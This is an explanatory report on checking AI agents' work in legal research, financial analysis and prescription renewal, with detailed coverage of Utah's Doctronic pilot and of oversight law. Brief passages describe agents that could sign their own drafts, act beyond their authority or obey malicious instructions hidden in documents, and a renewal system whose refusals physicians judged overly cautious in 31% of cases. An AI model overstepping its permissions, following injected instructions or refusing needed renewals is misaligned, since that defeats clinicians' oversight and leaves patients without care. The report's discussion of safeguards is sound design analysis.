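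Checking whether a case supports the point takes longer because someone has to read it. The quoted words may come from a dissenting judge, or from the court's summary of an argument it later rejected. A lawyer also needs to know whether a later court has overturned the decision. Commercial services called citators track this but require a paid subscription.

The search for missing cases usually takes longest, because it has no natural end. A brief with ten citations gives the lawyer ten things to look up, but it does not list the cases it should have cited. No study has timed the three checks side by side. As a rough guide, *Legal Research Bench* reports that its lawyers spent about four hours on each question, including time to write the question, the full answer and the marking scheme.

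*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should cover all three errors. It proposes testing whether the law adequately supports each important claim, given the court, the date and any authority the model left out. An answer can fail this test even if all its citations are genuine.

### What tests of legal tools have found

A Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in early commercial tools connected to legal databases. The study was published in 2025 but first appeared in 2024, so its figures describe products that are now several generations old. Those figures also include answers that cited real sources for claims the sources did not support, so the rate of invented cases was lower.

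Later in 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products, including ChatGPT, with lawyers from a US firm who could use any resource except generative AI. On about 200 legal research questions, the products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, particularly those that needed context or judgement. They also wrote shorter answers, and may have lost marks for leaving out points they considered too obvious. Companies could withdraw their products before publication, so the results may leave out some weaker ones.

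*Legal Research Bench* uses a stricter standard. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every point the lawyers considered necessary, about nine on average, and its citations are valid. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the 13 models in the original study, with 42.9% of 413 questions fully correct. It scored 85.4% with partial credit, so many of its failed answers were nearly complete.

Across all the models, 29.5% of answers omitted a point that the lawyers had given the highest weight, such as the central legal conclusion. Only 4.3% contained every necessary point but failed because of an invalid source. A lawyer who only looked up the citations would therefore have missed most of the faulty answers.

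Agents got 20.4% of the questions that required reconciling several authorities fully right, compared with 29.9% of the rest. Tools made a large difference. Without them, Claude Opus 4.8 got only 8.7% of the questions fully right. But agents that made more tool calls were not more accurate. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 calls per question and scored 15.5%.

Newer models have improved on these results. The table shows some of the scores on Vals AI's online leaderboard, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), as of 5 November.

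| Model | Fully correct | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.8% | $8.74 | 52 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 55.3% | $0.59 | 5 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.3% | $23.06 | 57 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.8% | $2.82 | 12 minutes |

The top three models on the leaderboard are effectively tied, since first and second place differ by one question out of 208. A law firm could pay 39 times as much per question for Claude Fable 5.1 as for Muse Spark and get the same score. Accuracy depends more on the area of law than on which of the three is used. Averaged over all models on the leaderboard, 48.8% of answers on health law were fully correct, compared with 15.9% on family law.

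These percentages should not be measured against the 69% that lawyers scored in the 2025 comparison, which gave partial credit. Nobody has published a score for lawyers on *Legal Research Bench*, and a busy lawyer might well leave out one of nine required points too. A model marked the answers, though it agreed with a panel of lawyers about as often as the lawyers agreed with one another.

Invented citations have become rarer, but not steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson asked eight versions of ChatGPT to write 92 legal documents each. About 25% of the citations from early versions were false. The rate fell to 1.2% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. More recent models do better on a different test, which gives an agent a client's documents. Artificial Analysis reports about three material hallucinations per 100 tasks for OpenAI's GPT-6.2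 Astra.

### Software that checks citations

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also tested whether agents could find bad citations. They took excerpts from real briefs written before ChatGPT and added errors to half of them. Some errors were citations that matched no case or a different case. Others were wrong page numbers, quotations with a word or two changed, and misstatements of what the court had decided.

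An agent built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but 59% of the passages it flagged were fine. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, found only 62.8%, but 24% of its flags were false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset were false, so in a real brief with fewer mistakes, a larger share of the flags would probably be false alarms.

GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated decisions, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, so the agent could not always check them. Weaker models tended to treat a case as invented if CourtListener did not have it. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of the genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, compared with 25% for GPT-5.

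The agents also found more than ten typing errors that the original human authors had made, so this kind of check is useful even for a brief written without AI. But the check starts from the citations in the document. None of the planted errors was a missing case, so the test did not measure how well an agent would notice one.

### Trials of speed and quality

Randomised trials have found more favourable results for people working with these tools, although most participants have been students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues assigned law students to work with Vincent AI, which draws on a legal database; with OpenAI's o1-preview, which was not connected to one; or without AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work.

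AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% on five of six tasks. Students using Vincent AI, which has access to real sources, produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. Access to sources therefore seems to have prevented some errors that o1-preview's stronger reasoning did not.

How AI help is presented may matter as much as the model. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) cites an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. When AI highlighted the relevant passages, the students finished 30% faster with no measured loss of quality. Summaries improved neither speed nor quality. A careful reader still has to check a summary against the document, while a highlight directs the reader to the original text.

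The same paper reports a randomised trial of an assistant for reviewing default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond to a claim. The assistant highlights and cites the documents in debt collection cases. Reviewers who used it were faster and more accurate. They checked a known set of documents, which is easier to do completely than an open search for relevant law.

### Where verification failed in court

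On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two cases that did not exist. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted she had not checked the citations properly and could not explain where they came from. She denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine whether AI was responsible.

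Looking up each citation before filing would have exposed the problem. The court removed both citations from the lawyer's brief, along with the arguments that relied on them, so her client lost part of the appeal. It also referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

An English case from 2026 shows that a lawyer can pick up an invented citation without setting out to use a legal AI tool. A senior prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory. A firm that checks only the output of its approved research tool would miss a citation found this way.

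Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a third case, in which a lawyer responded to a warning but made the wrong check. The lawyer learned that the quotations in a filing were invented, although the cases were real. The corrected filing dropped the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. The lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had written an AI policy and trained over 200 staff. The court did not penalise the firm, but the lawyer had to pay $2,500 personally.

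Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known count of such cases. His database contained 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 when Robert's article appeared. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. The latest figures may still rise, since a court can take months to deal with a filing.

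Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database generally includes a case only when a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, and research that missed a relevant case would rarely qualify. A fall in the count is therefore good evidence that courts are catching fewer invented cases, but weak evidence that legal research has become more complete.

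### The duty of the person who signs

Lawyers cannot pass responsibility for a filing to the software. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the filing's legal arguments have a basis in existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The rule also applies to people who represent themselves.

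In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advised that lawyers need to independently verify AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. In England, the High Court held in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It also expected the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure lawyers do so.

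These duties are easier to enforce against false citations than against omissions, because anyone can show that a cited case does not exist. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to tell a court about controlling decisions that go directly against their client, but only those they know about. A lawyer whose agent missed such a decision may have researched the case poorly without having hidden anything.

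### Agents that read company filings

Financial analysts also work from public documents. US companies file their accounts in a government database called EDGAR, so a reviewer can trace a figure to its source and repeat the calculation. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) tests agents on questions about these filings. The agents can search EDGAR and the web, read documents, look up share prices and use a calculator.

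| Model | Score | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.4% | $4.38 | 16 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.4% | $2.00 | 3 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 60.0% | $0.76 | 3 minutes |

The scores, from 29 October, include partial credit, but an answer that misses an essential fact or number gets none. Fewer answers are entirely correct. Vals AI gives two figures for the best model's share of entirely correct answers, 50.9% and 55.8%. The best agents scored above 80% on analysing company earnings but only 34.5% on building financial models, where an early mistake affects every later number.

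The questions are harder than in the previous version of the test. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.4% on that version in June, according to Vals AI, and 51.5% on this one. Vals AI has since replaced the October version as well, so a score means little without the test version.

In one sample question, an analyst can get a wrong answer from correct figures. The question is whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe rebates if they spend less than 80% or 85% of their premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan. In 2020 Centene spent $86.3 billion of its $100.1 billion in premiums on care, or 86.2%, which is above both minimums.

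If an agent divided Centene's medical costs by its combined premium and service revenue of $103.8 billion, it would get 83.1% and might conclude that the company owed rebates on plans with an 85% minimum. Both revenue figures appear in the company's accounts, so looking up the number would not reveal the mistake. The reviewer has to know which denominator the rule requires, as with the screening rate whose denominator wrongly included women who have no cervix.

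Even the correct company-wide ratio does not fully answer the question, because the rule applies to individual plans. Centene's accounts for 2020 recorded $238 million owed under it. The model's answer mentioned this in a note and received full marks, but a summary that kept only the word "no" would have misled its reader.

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, applies its existing rules to AI. Its Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a system for supervising its business and staff, whatever technology they use. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that their many steps can make results hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where a person should stay involved, how to limit what agents can do, and how to record their actions.

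### How the checks compare with medicine

A reviewer can check a legal citation or a figure from a company's accounts in minutes, usually against a public source. Checking a pharmacist's count of patients on semaglutide requires access to private records and knowledge of how medical practices enter prescriptions. Opposing lawyers also gain from exposing an invented case in a legal filing, but nobody has a similar incentive to find a fault in the pharmacist's query.

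That advantage largely disappears when the research misses something. An opponent will point out a missed case that hurts the lawyer's argument, but has no reason to mention one that would help it. Even if the agent's search missed a helpful case, every citation in the brief can be genuine and accurate, just as all 205 patients on the pharmacist's list can belong there while 35 others receive no letter. The lawyer can find the missing case only by searching beyond the brief.

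## Approval before the system acts, and what the law requires

An agent that can order tests, renew prescriptions, refer patients or edit their records may act on its own mistake before anyone has checked its work, whereas a lawyer who receives a flawed research memo can correct it before filing anything. The usual safeguard is to let the agent prepare an action and leave a clinician to complete it.

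### From draft to signed order

Ye and colleagues describe this draft-and-approve design for supervised agents, the highest level on their scale. Suppose a patient asks to renew metformin, a common diabetes drug. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, so it can build up to dangerous levels in someone whose kidneys are failing.

The agent first gathers the information needed for a decision, including the current prescription, the latest kidney test, the patient's other drugs and any allergies. It then enters the drug, dose and quantity in the form a doctor would use. The record system saves the order as pending, so the pharmacy doesn't receive it yet. At this point, ordinary software can reject the order if the dose is outside the normal range or the drug interacts with another the patient takes.

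A clinician then opens the order and sees the reasons for it alongside. The kidney test result and its date are much more useful than "Kidney function normal", because a normal result from two years ago is weak evidence of how the patient's kidneys are working today. The display should also list anything the agent looked for and did not find. The clinician signs, edits or rejects the order.

The signature should cover only the version of the order the clinician saw. If the agent changes the dose afterwards, or a new kidney result arrives before the order goes out, the system should cancel the approval and request a new one. Otherwise the clinician could approve 500 mg and the pharmacy could receive an order for 1,000 mg.

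The log records the agent's draft, the data displayed, the clinician's name and decision, any edits, and the version the pharmacy received. The hospital can then tell whether an error came from the agent or from the clinician's edit, and how long each order was open before someone signed it.

### Which actions need approval

Two questions settle most cases: how easily someone can undo the action, and how much harm it could do first.

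| Action | How a person could undo it | Possible harm | Reasonable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft note that only its author can see | Delete it | Very little | A log |
| Book a routine appointment | Cancel it | Inconvenience | Review afterwards |
| Add a penicillin allergy to the record | Delete it, though others may already have relied on it | Less suitable antibiotics for years | Approval |
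| Cancel an urgent cancer referral | Send it again, after a delay | A later diagnosis | Approval |
| Renew a long-standing prescription | Cancel it, until the patient takes the drug | Slight to severe, depending on the drug | Approval, perhaps relaxed for the safest drugs |
| Order a dose of chemotherapy | Impossible once the patient has received it | Death | Approval and a second check |

Most of these actions become harder to undo with time, so a hospital can sometimes hold a low-risk order for a few hours to give a pharmacist or doctor a chance to stop it. The number of patients also matters, because 240 mistaken appointments could fill a clinic for a month, while one is only a nuisance.

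Declining to act can also cause harm. An agent that refuses to renew a blood pressure drug may leave the patient without it, so refusals need to reach a clinician just as much as approvals do.

### Why more approvals can mean less checking

Requiring approval for every action may not be the safest policy, because each request takes some of the reviewer's attention. A doctor with 20 minutes a day for approvals can spend a minute on each of 20 requests, but only 12 seconds on each of 100.

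Suppose 4 of the 100 requests are harmful and the doctor, spending 12 seconds on each request, catches 40% of the harmful ones, or 1.6 a day on average. The hospital then drops approval for the 80 requests that are easiest to undo, which leaves the doctor a minute for each of the other 20. Three of the four harmful requests are among those 20. If the doctor catches 70% of these three, the average rises to 2.1 a day, even though the fourth goes through unchecked. If the extra time raises the catch rate only to 50%, the average falls to 1.5, slightly below the 1.6 caught when the doctor reviewed every request.

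Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent, who switch off manual approval more often than newer users do, may be reacting to the same pressure.

A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers have stopped paying attention. If 98% of an agent's drafts are sound, a careful doctor should approve about 98% of them. To test whether doctors are checking the drafts, a hospital can add a few deliberately wrong ones to the queue, block them from reaching a pharmacy, and count how many the doctors sign. The time each order stays open is a cruder sign, though nobody can check a kidney result, a drug list and a dose in three seconds.

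Grouping similar requests into one approval saves effort, but the reviewer can miss a reason to refuse one of them. A pharmacist could approve 240 medication review letters with one signature after checking the list and the wording. Approving 240 prescription changes this way would be much riskier, because the reason to refuse a change may be in that patient's history.

### Why an agent needs its own account

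Giving an agent a doctor's login is the simplest way to connect it to a record system, but the agent could then sign its own drafts without the doctor's approval, because the doctor's account can sign orders.

An agent with its own account can be allowed to read certain records and create drafts but not to release the drafts. The record system then enforces the limit whatever the model does. This also contains the damage if the agent reads a malicious instruction hidden in a document or web page, since an instruction to send a prescription would fail.

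Giving an agent its own account lets the log distinguish its actions from a doctor's. If the agent opens 4,000 records overnight under Dr Patel's name, nobody can later tell which ones Dr Patel opened. The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to give each user of a system with electronic patient data a unique identifier, so that the hospital can trace who did what. A separate account also lets the hospital switch off a faulty agent without locking a doctor out.

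However, the agent's account shouldn't widen anyone's access. If a receptionist asks the agent a question, it should be able to read only what both of them have permission to see. The log should record both identities.

### Utah's plan to remove review in stages

Under draft-and-approve, a clinician reviews every case. Utah is testing whether a state can start with that arrangement and then remove the clinician in stages. In January 2026 it launched a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions online. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

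The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months and may be extended once, by up to 12 more. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a treatment plan.

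*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 eligible drugs, including metformin, for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs. Semaglutide is absent, but Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that he hopes to add drugs of its type once the system has proved safe.

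A patient first proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or prescription label. The system compares the photograph with the patient's records from Surescripts, a network that holds prescription histories. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system prepares one.

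Physician review is meant to shrink in three phases.

| Phase | Who it covers | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase two, physicians still review everything, but later than in phase one, so a patient may have collected and taken the drug before anyone sees a mistake. The agreement sets no deadline for this review. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on only 10% of cases, which conflicts with the agreement.

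In every phase, the system must refer a case to a physician when, for example, a newer prescription has a different dose, information conflicts, the case falls outside the guidelines, or there are signs that the drug may be causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician, and pharmacists can see which renewals came from an AI system.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before moving to the next phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but the description of the phases sets no minimum score. In a later letter to its medical board, the state says only that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one. Deciding how many cases without problems would justify less review is a statistical question, and 250 patients is a small number for detecting rare harms.

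### What the pilot has reported

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where its system and the physicians disagreed as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

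Fierce Healthcare reported results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

For every 1,000 requests, these rates imply about 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and neither physician would accept about 22 based on the information the system had gathered. Those 22 may still be safe, since a doctor might approve the drug after asking for more information. But in phase three they would go straight to the pharmacy, and the monthly sample would include only one or two of them.

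The 97% figure is also biased in the system's favor. A second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, which could only raise the agreement rate. If a second physician had also reviewed the approved cases, they might have questioned some of them.

When the system declined to renew and referred a patient for clinical reasons, physicians agreed 69% of the time and considered the other 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay but could also let through more renewals that a physician would have stopped. The company would need to measure both effects after any change.

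All these figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, so every result so far describes a system under physician oversight. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

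### The dispute over the pilot

In a letter of 20 April signed by eleven members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. The members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may need to adjust the dose, check for side effects and new interactions, and check whether the drug still works. Without that review, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

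The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that medical professionals examined the plan before launch, that Doctronic reports every month, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot. The state's main reason for not suspending the pilot was that a physician still reviewed every renewal. This is a good answer to the charge that patients were in danger in April, but it doesn't address the board's concern about what happens when that review ends.

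In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) offered a better defence of the pilot by comparing it with ordinary practice instead of with an ideal doctor. Clinicians often work through refill requests in a queue, paying limited attention to recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they can't see. In Utah, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission. Requiring the AI system to have the patient's full record would hold it to a standard that several of these services don't meet.

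The memo also concedes much of the board's case. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not kidney tests, blood pressure readings, hospital letters or a doctor's note that the patient should stop taking a drug. This information matters most in treating long-term conditions, which are what the pilot covers. A pharmacist who gives an emergency refill at least talks to the patient and may know them.

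The office nonetheless recommended that sharing the full record stay optional. Doctronic would ask patients to share it or take a free video appointment, and would record the reason if they declined both. The office worried that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also argued that the drug list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, for which the memo names kidney tests as relevant, and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug for which it proposes a compulsory blood test.

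Other proposals in the memo would tighten the rules for riskier drugs. Doctronic would drop flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Before renewing certain drugs that prevent blood clots, the system would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and would refer the patient to a physician if any answer was yes. Patients on these drugs would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. These changes address specific objections from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, which suggests the doctors' criticism was useful even though the state rejected their main demand.

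Relations have since improved. The state and the medical board have formed a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to express its own concern and urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Utah widened the programme in October, adding pilots for first-time acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor therapy plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). The acne system, from Nolla Health, also has three stages of physician review. A first prescription is a harder decision than a renewal, because no doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has no history of tolerating it. This time the state announced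 outside evaluators along with the pilots (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

### What the law asks for

Utah had to waive some of its own rules to run its pilot. Elsewhere, the law generally assumes that a person stays involved, but it is less specific about what that person must do.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

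Neither article requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 explicitly requires approval before action only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database. In most cases, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A hospital could therefore comply without a signature on every order if its oversight is effective and fits the risk.

These duties do not yet apply to medical AI that counts as high-risk because it is a regulated medical device. The Act as passed in 2024 applies them to such products from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028.

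In the United States, much of what the law requires depends on whether the software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Federal law exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA explains how it interprets this condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026.

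Under the guidance, the software should give the clinician enough information about its inputs, logic and supporting evidence to judge a recommendation. Software for urgent decisions generally falls outside the exemption, because the clinician may not have time to review that information. The 2026 version is more permissive about software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold.

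The metformin draft could meet the review condition if the doctor can see the kidney result, its date and the guideline, but probably not if the doctor sees only a message such as "renewal appropriate". An agent that sends the prescription itself fits the exemption poorly because it does more than advise a professional. The FDA has still signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

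Some states reserve particular decisions for clinicians. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI to help process requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI from making therapeutic decisions independently in psychotherapy and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates.

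### Whether the named reviewer can disagree

These laws are only as useful as the review they produce. A reviewer needs enough time to examine a case, enough information to find a mistake, and enough authority to stop the action, and a signature doesn't prove that the reviewer had any of these.

Time for review is short even without AI, as Utah's account of refill queues shows. The California and Illinois laws specify who must decide but set no minimum time for the decision. A doctor who signs 60 treatment plans in an hour, at one minute each, may still satisfy the wording of such a law.

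The FDA's condition addresses information more directly, but it concerns what the software makes possible, not what the doctor does. Clinicians often miss errors even when they have the whole case. In Utah, a physician who sees only the patient's answers and the Surescripts record can carefully confirm that the system followed the guideline and still give a wrong approval because they don't know about last week's kidney test.

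Authority is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. Phase one physicians in Utah can delay a renewal, and they questioned 9% of the system's recommendations, so they were not approving everything automatically. But they work for the company whose system they are checking. A request for more information brought in a second physician, who disagreed with the request in most cases. The disagreement may reflect normal differences between doctors, but it could also teach reviewers that approving is less trouble than objecting.

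Under the agreement, the state promises not to discipline a health professional who relies on the system "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. In phase three, physicians would review at most a tenth of renewals, so a prescription could carry the name of someone who never saw the case. The protection is fair to that person, who had no chance to prevent an error, but patients cannot tell from the name whether a doctor checked the prescription.

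The agreement preserves patients' right to seek compensation from Doctronic for mistakes. But the state found in its May memo that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not settled whether such a company bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

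A hospital can test its own oversight more easily than a court can. It can check whether rejecting an order takes more clicks than signing it, whether reviewers have protected time, and whether anyone has ever overruled the agent and had the decision stand. If the log shows no rejections in thousands of orders, either the agent makes very few errors or reviewers are approving orders without checking them.

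### What hospitals are keeping for people

Most health system leaders still seem to want a person to make the final check. In a survey described in *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (Becker's Hospital Review), 75% said they rely on people to validate AI output, and half said AI should support human decisions instead of replacing clinical tasks. Only 12.5% said fully autonomous AI had given them the most value so far. These percentages are all multiples of 12.5, so the survey may have had as few as eight respondents.

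Bruce (2026) reported in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* that in October 2026, technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other organisations were still ruling out some uses of AI. That month, University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other organisations signed contracts with the state of Utah to test AI tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

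Some leaders also expect their current limits to be temporary. Deepti Pandita, chief AI officer at UCI Health in California, said her organisation was already rewriting its 2023 rules. Those rules still keep a person in the loop, but she said future ones may not. Her comments appear in *Beyond the Pilot* (2026), a report by Qventus, a company that sells AI to hospitals.

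## When expert review is worth its cost

A hospital that wants people to make the final check still has to decide which cases to check. Expert time doesn't get cheaper as model prices fall, so checking every case can cost more than the mistakes it prevents. Ipeirotis and Zheng counted correct answers per hour, but that measure isn't enough to decide which cases need review because it gives a wrong clinic time the same weight as a wrong dose.

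### The review inequality

The calculation needs the probability that an output is wrong (p), the share of errors the reviewer catches (d), the average loss from an uncaught error (L) and the cost of one review (r). A review saves p·d·L on average, so it is worth doing when

p·d·L > r + expected harm from wrong changes.

The last term covers good outputs that the reviewer makes worse. If the reviewer wrongly changes a share f of good outputs, and each such change causes harm W, the expected harm is (1 − p)·f·W.

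Suppose an agent's output is wrong 5% of the time, an uncaught error costs $2,000, and a review costs $40. The reviewer catches 60% of the errors and never introduces one. Without review, the expected cost per case is 0.05 × $2,000 = $100. With review, it is $80: $40 for the reviewer and $40 for the errors the reviewer misses. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the errors, the expected cost with review rises to $110, which is more than the cost without it.

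Review breaks even here when the reviewer catches 40% of errors. Clinicians' measured catch rates fall both above and below that figure, so a hospital can't assume that its reviewers exceed it.

Even rare wrong changes can cancel the benefit of review, as the radiologists' results suggested. If the reviewer spoils 1% of the good outputs and each error costs $2,000, the harm averages $19 per case, nearly all of the $20 that review saved.

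The same inequality gives a break-even error rate. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) states the standard cost-loss rule, which is to review an answer when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss that review prevents. This reviewer prevents an average loss of 0.6 × $2,000 = $1,200 per faulty case, so the threshold is $40/$1,200, or 3.3%. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves an equivalent rule and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every kind of output. A misread account number and a misread footnote differ in their consequences and in how easily a reviewer can check them.

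### How long a review should take

A reviewer who spends longer on a draft finds more of its errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each further minute has the same chance of exposing a remaining error. In its worked example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, while a missed error takes up ten hours of someone's time. Checking then saves time overall only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong.

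Above that rate, a reviewer who knows how often the model errs should spend about 12 minutes on a draft if the model is wrong 10% of the time, but less than a minute if the model is wrong 1% of the time. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished work contains an error. A better model therefore saves the reviewer time without making the work more accurate, until the model is good enough that nobody needs to check it. Making errors easier to find, for instance by linking each figure to its source, improves the finished work.

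The model also estimates the time lost to misplaced trust. A reviewer who believes a language model's error rate is 1% when it is actually 10% saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors. After accounting for the time spent dealing with those errors, the net loss is about 33 minutes. Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on AI reviewers checking figures from company filings. When the instructions understated the drafting model's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may respond less sharply to such instructions.

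### Reviewing only the riskiest cases

Suppose a risk score sends 20% of cases to an expert, and those cases contain 70% of the errors. The hospital spends $8 per case on review. The expert catches 60% of the errors in those cases, or 42% of all errors, which leaves an expected loss of $58.

| Policy | Review cost per case | Loss from uncaught errors | Total | Uncaught errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
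| No review | $0 | $100 | $100 | 50 |
| Full review, 60% caught | $40 | $40 | $80 | 20 |
| Full review, 30% caught | $40 | $70 | $110 | 35 |
| Selective review, 60% caught | $8 | $58 | $66 | 29 |

Selective review is cheapest because errors are concentrated in the selected cases. In that fifth of cases, 17.5% of outputs are wrong and each review saves $210 on average. In the rest, 1.9% are wrong, so a $40 review would save only $22.50 on average.

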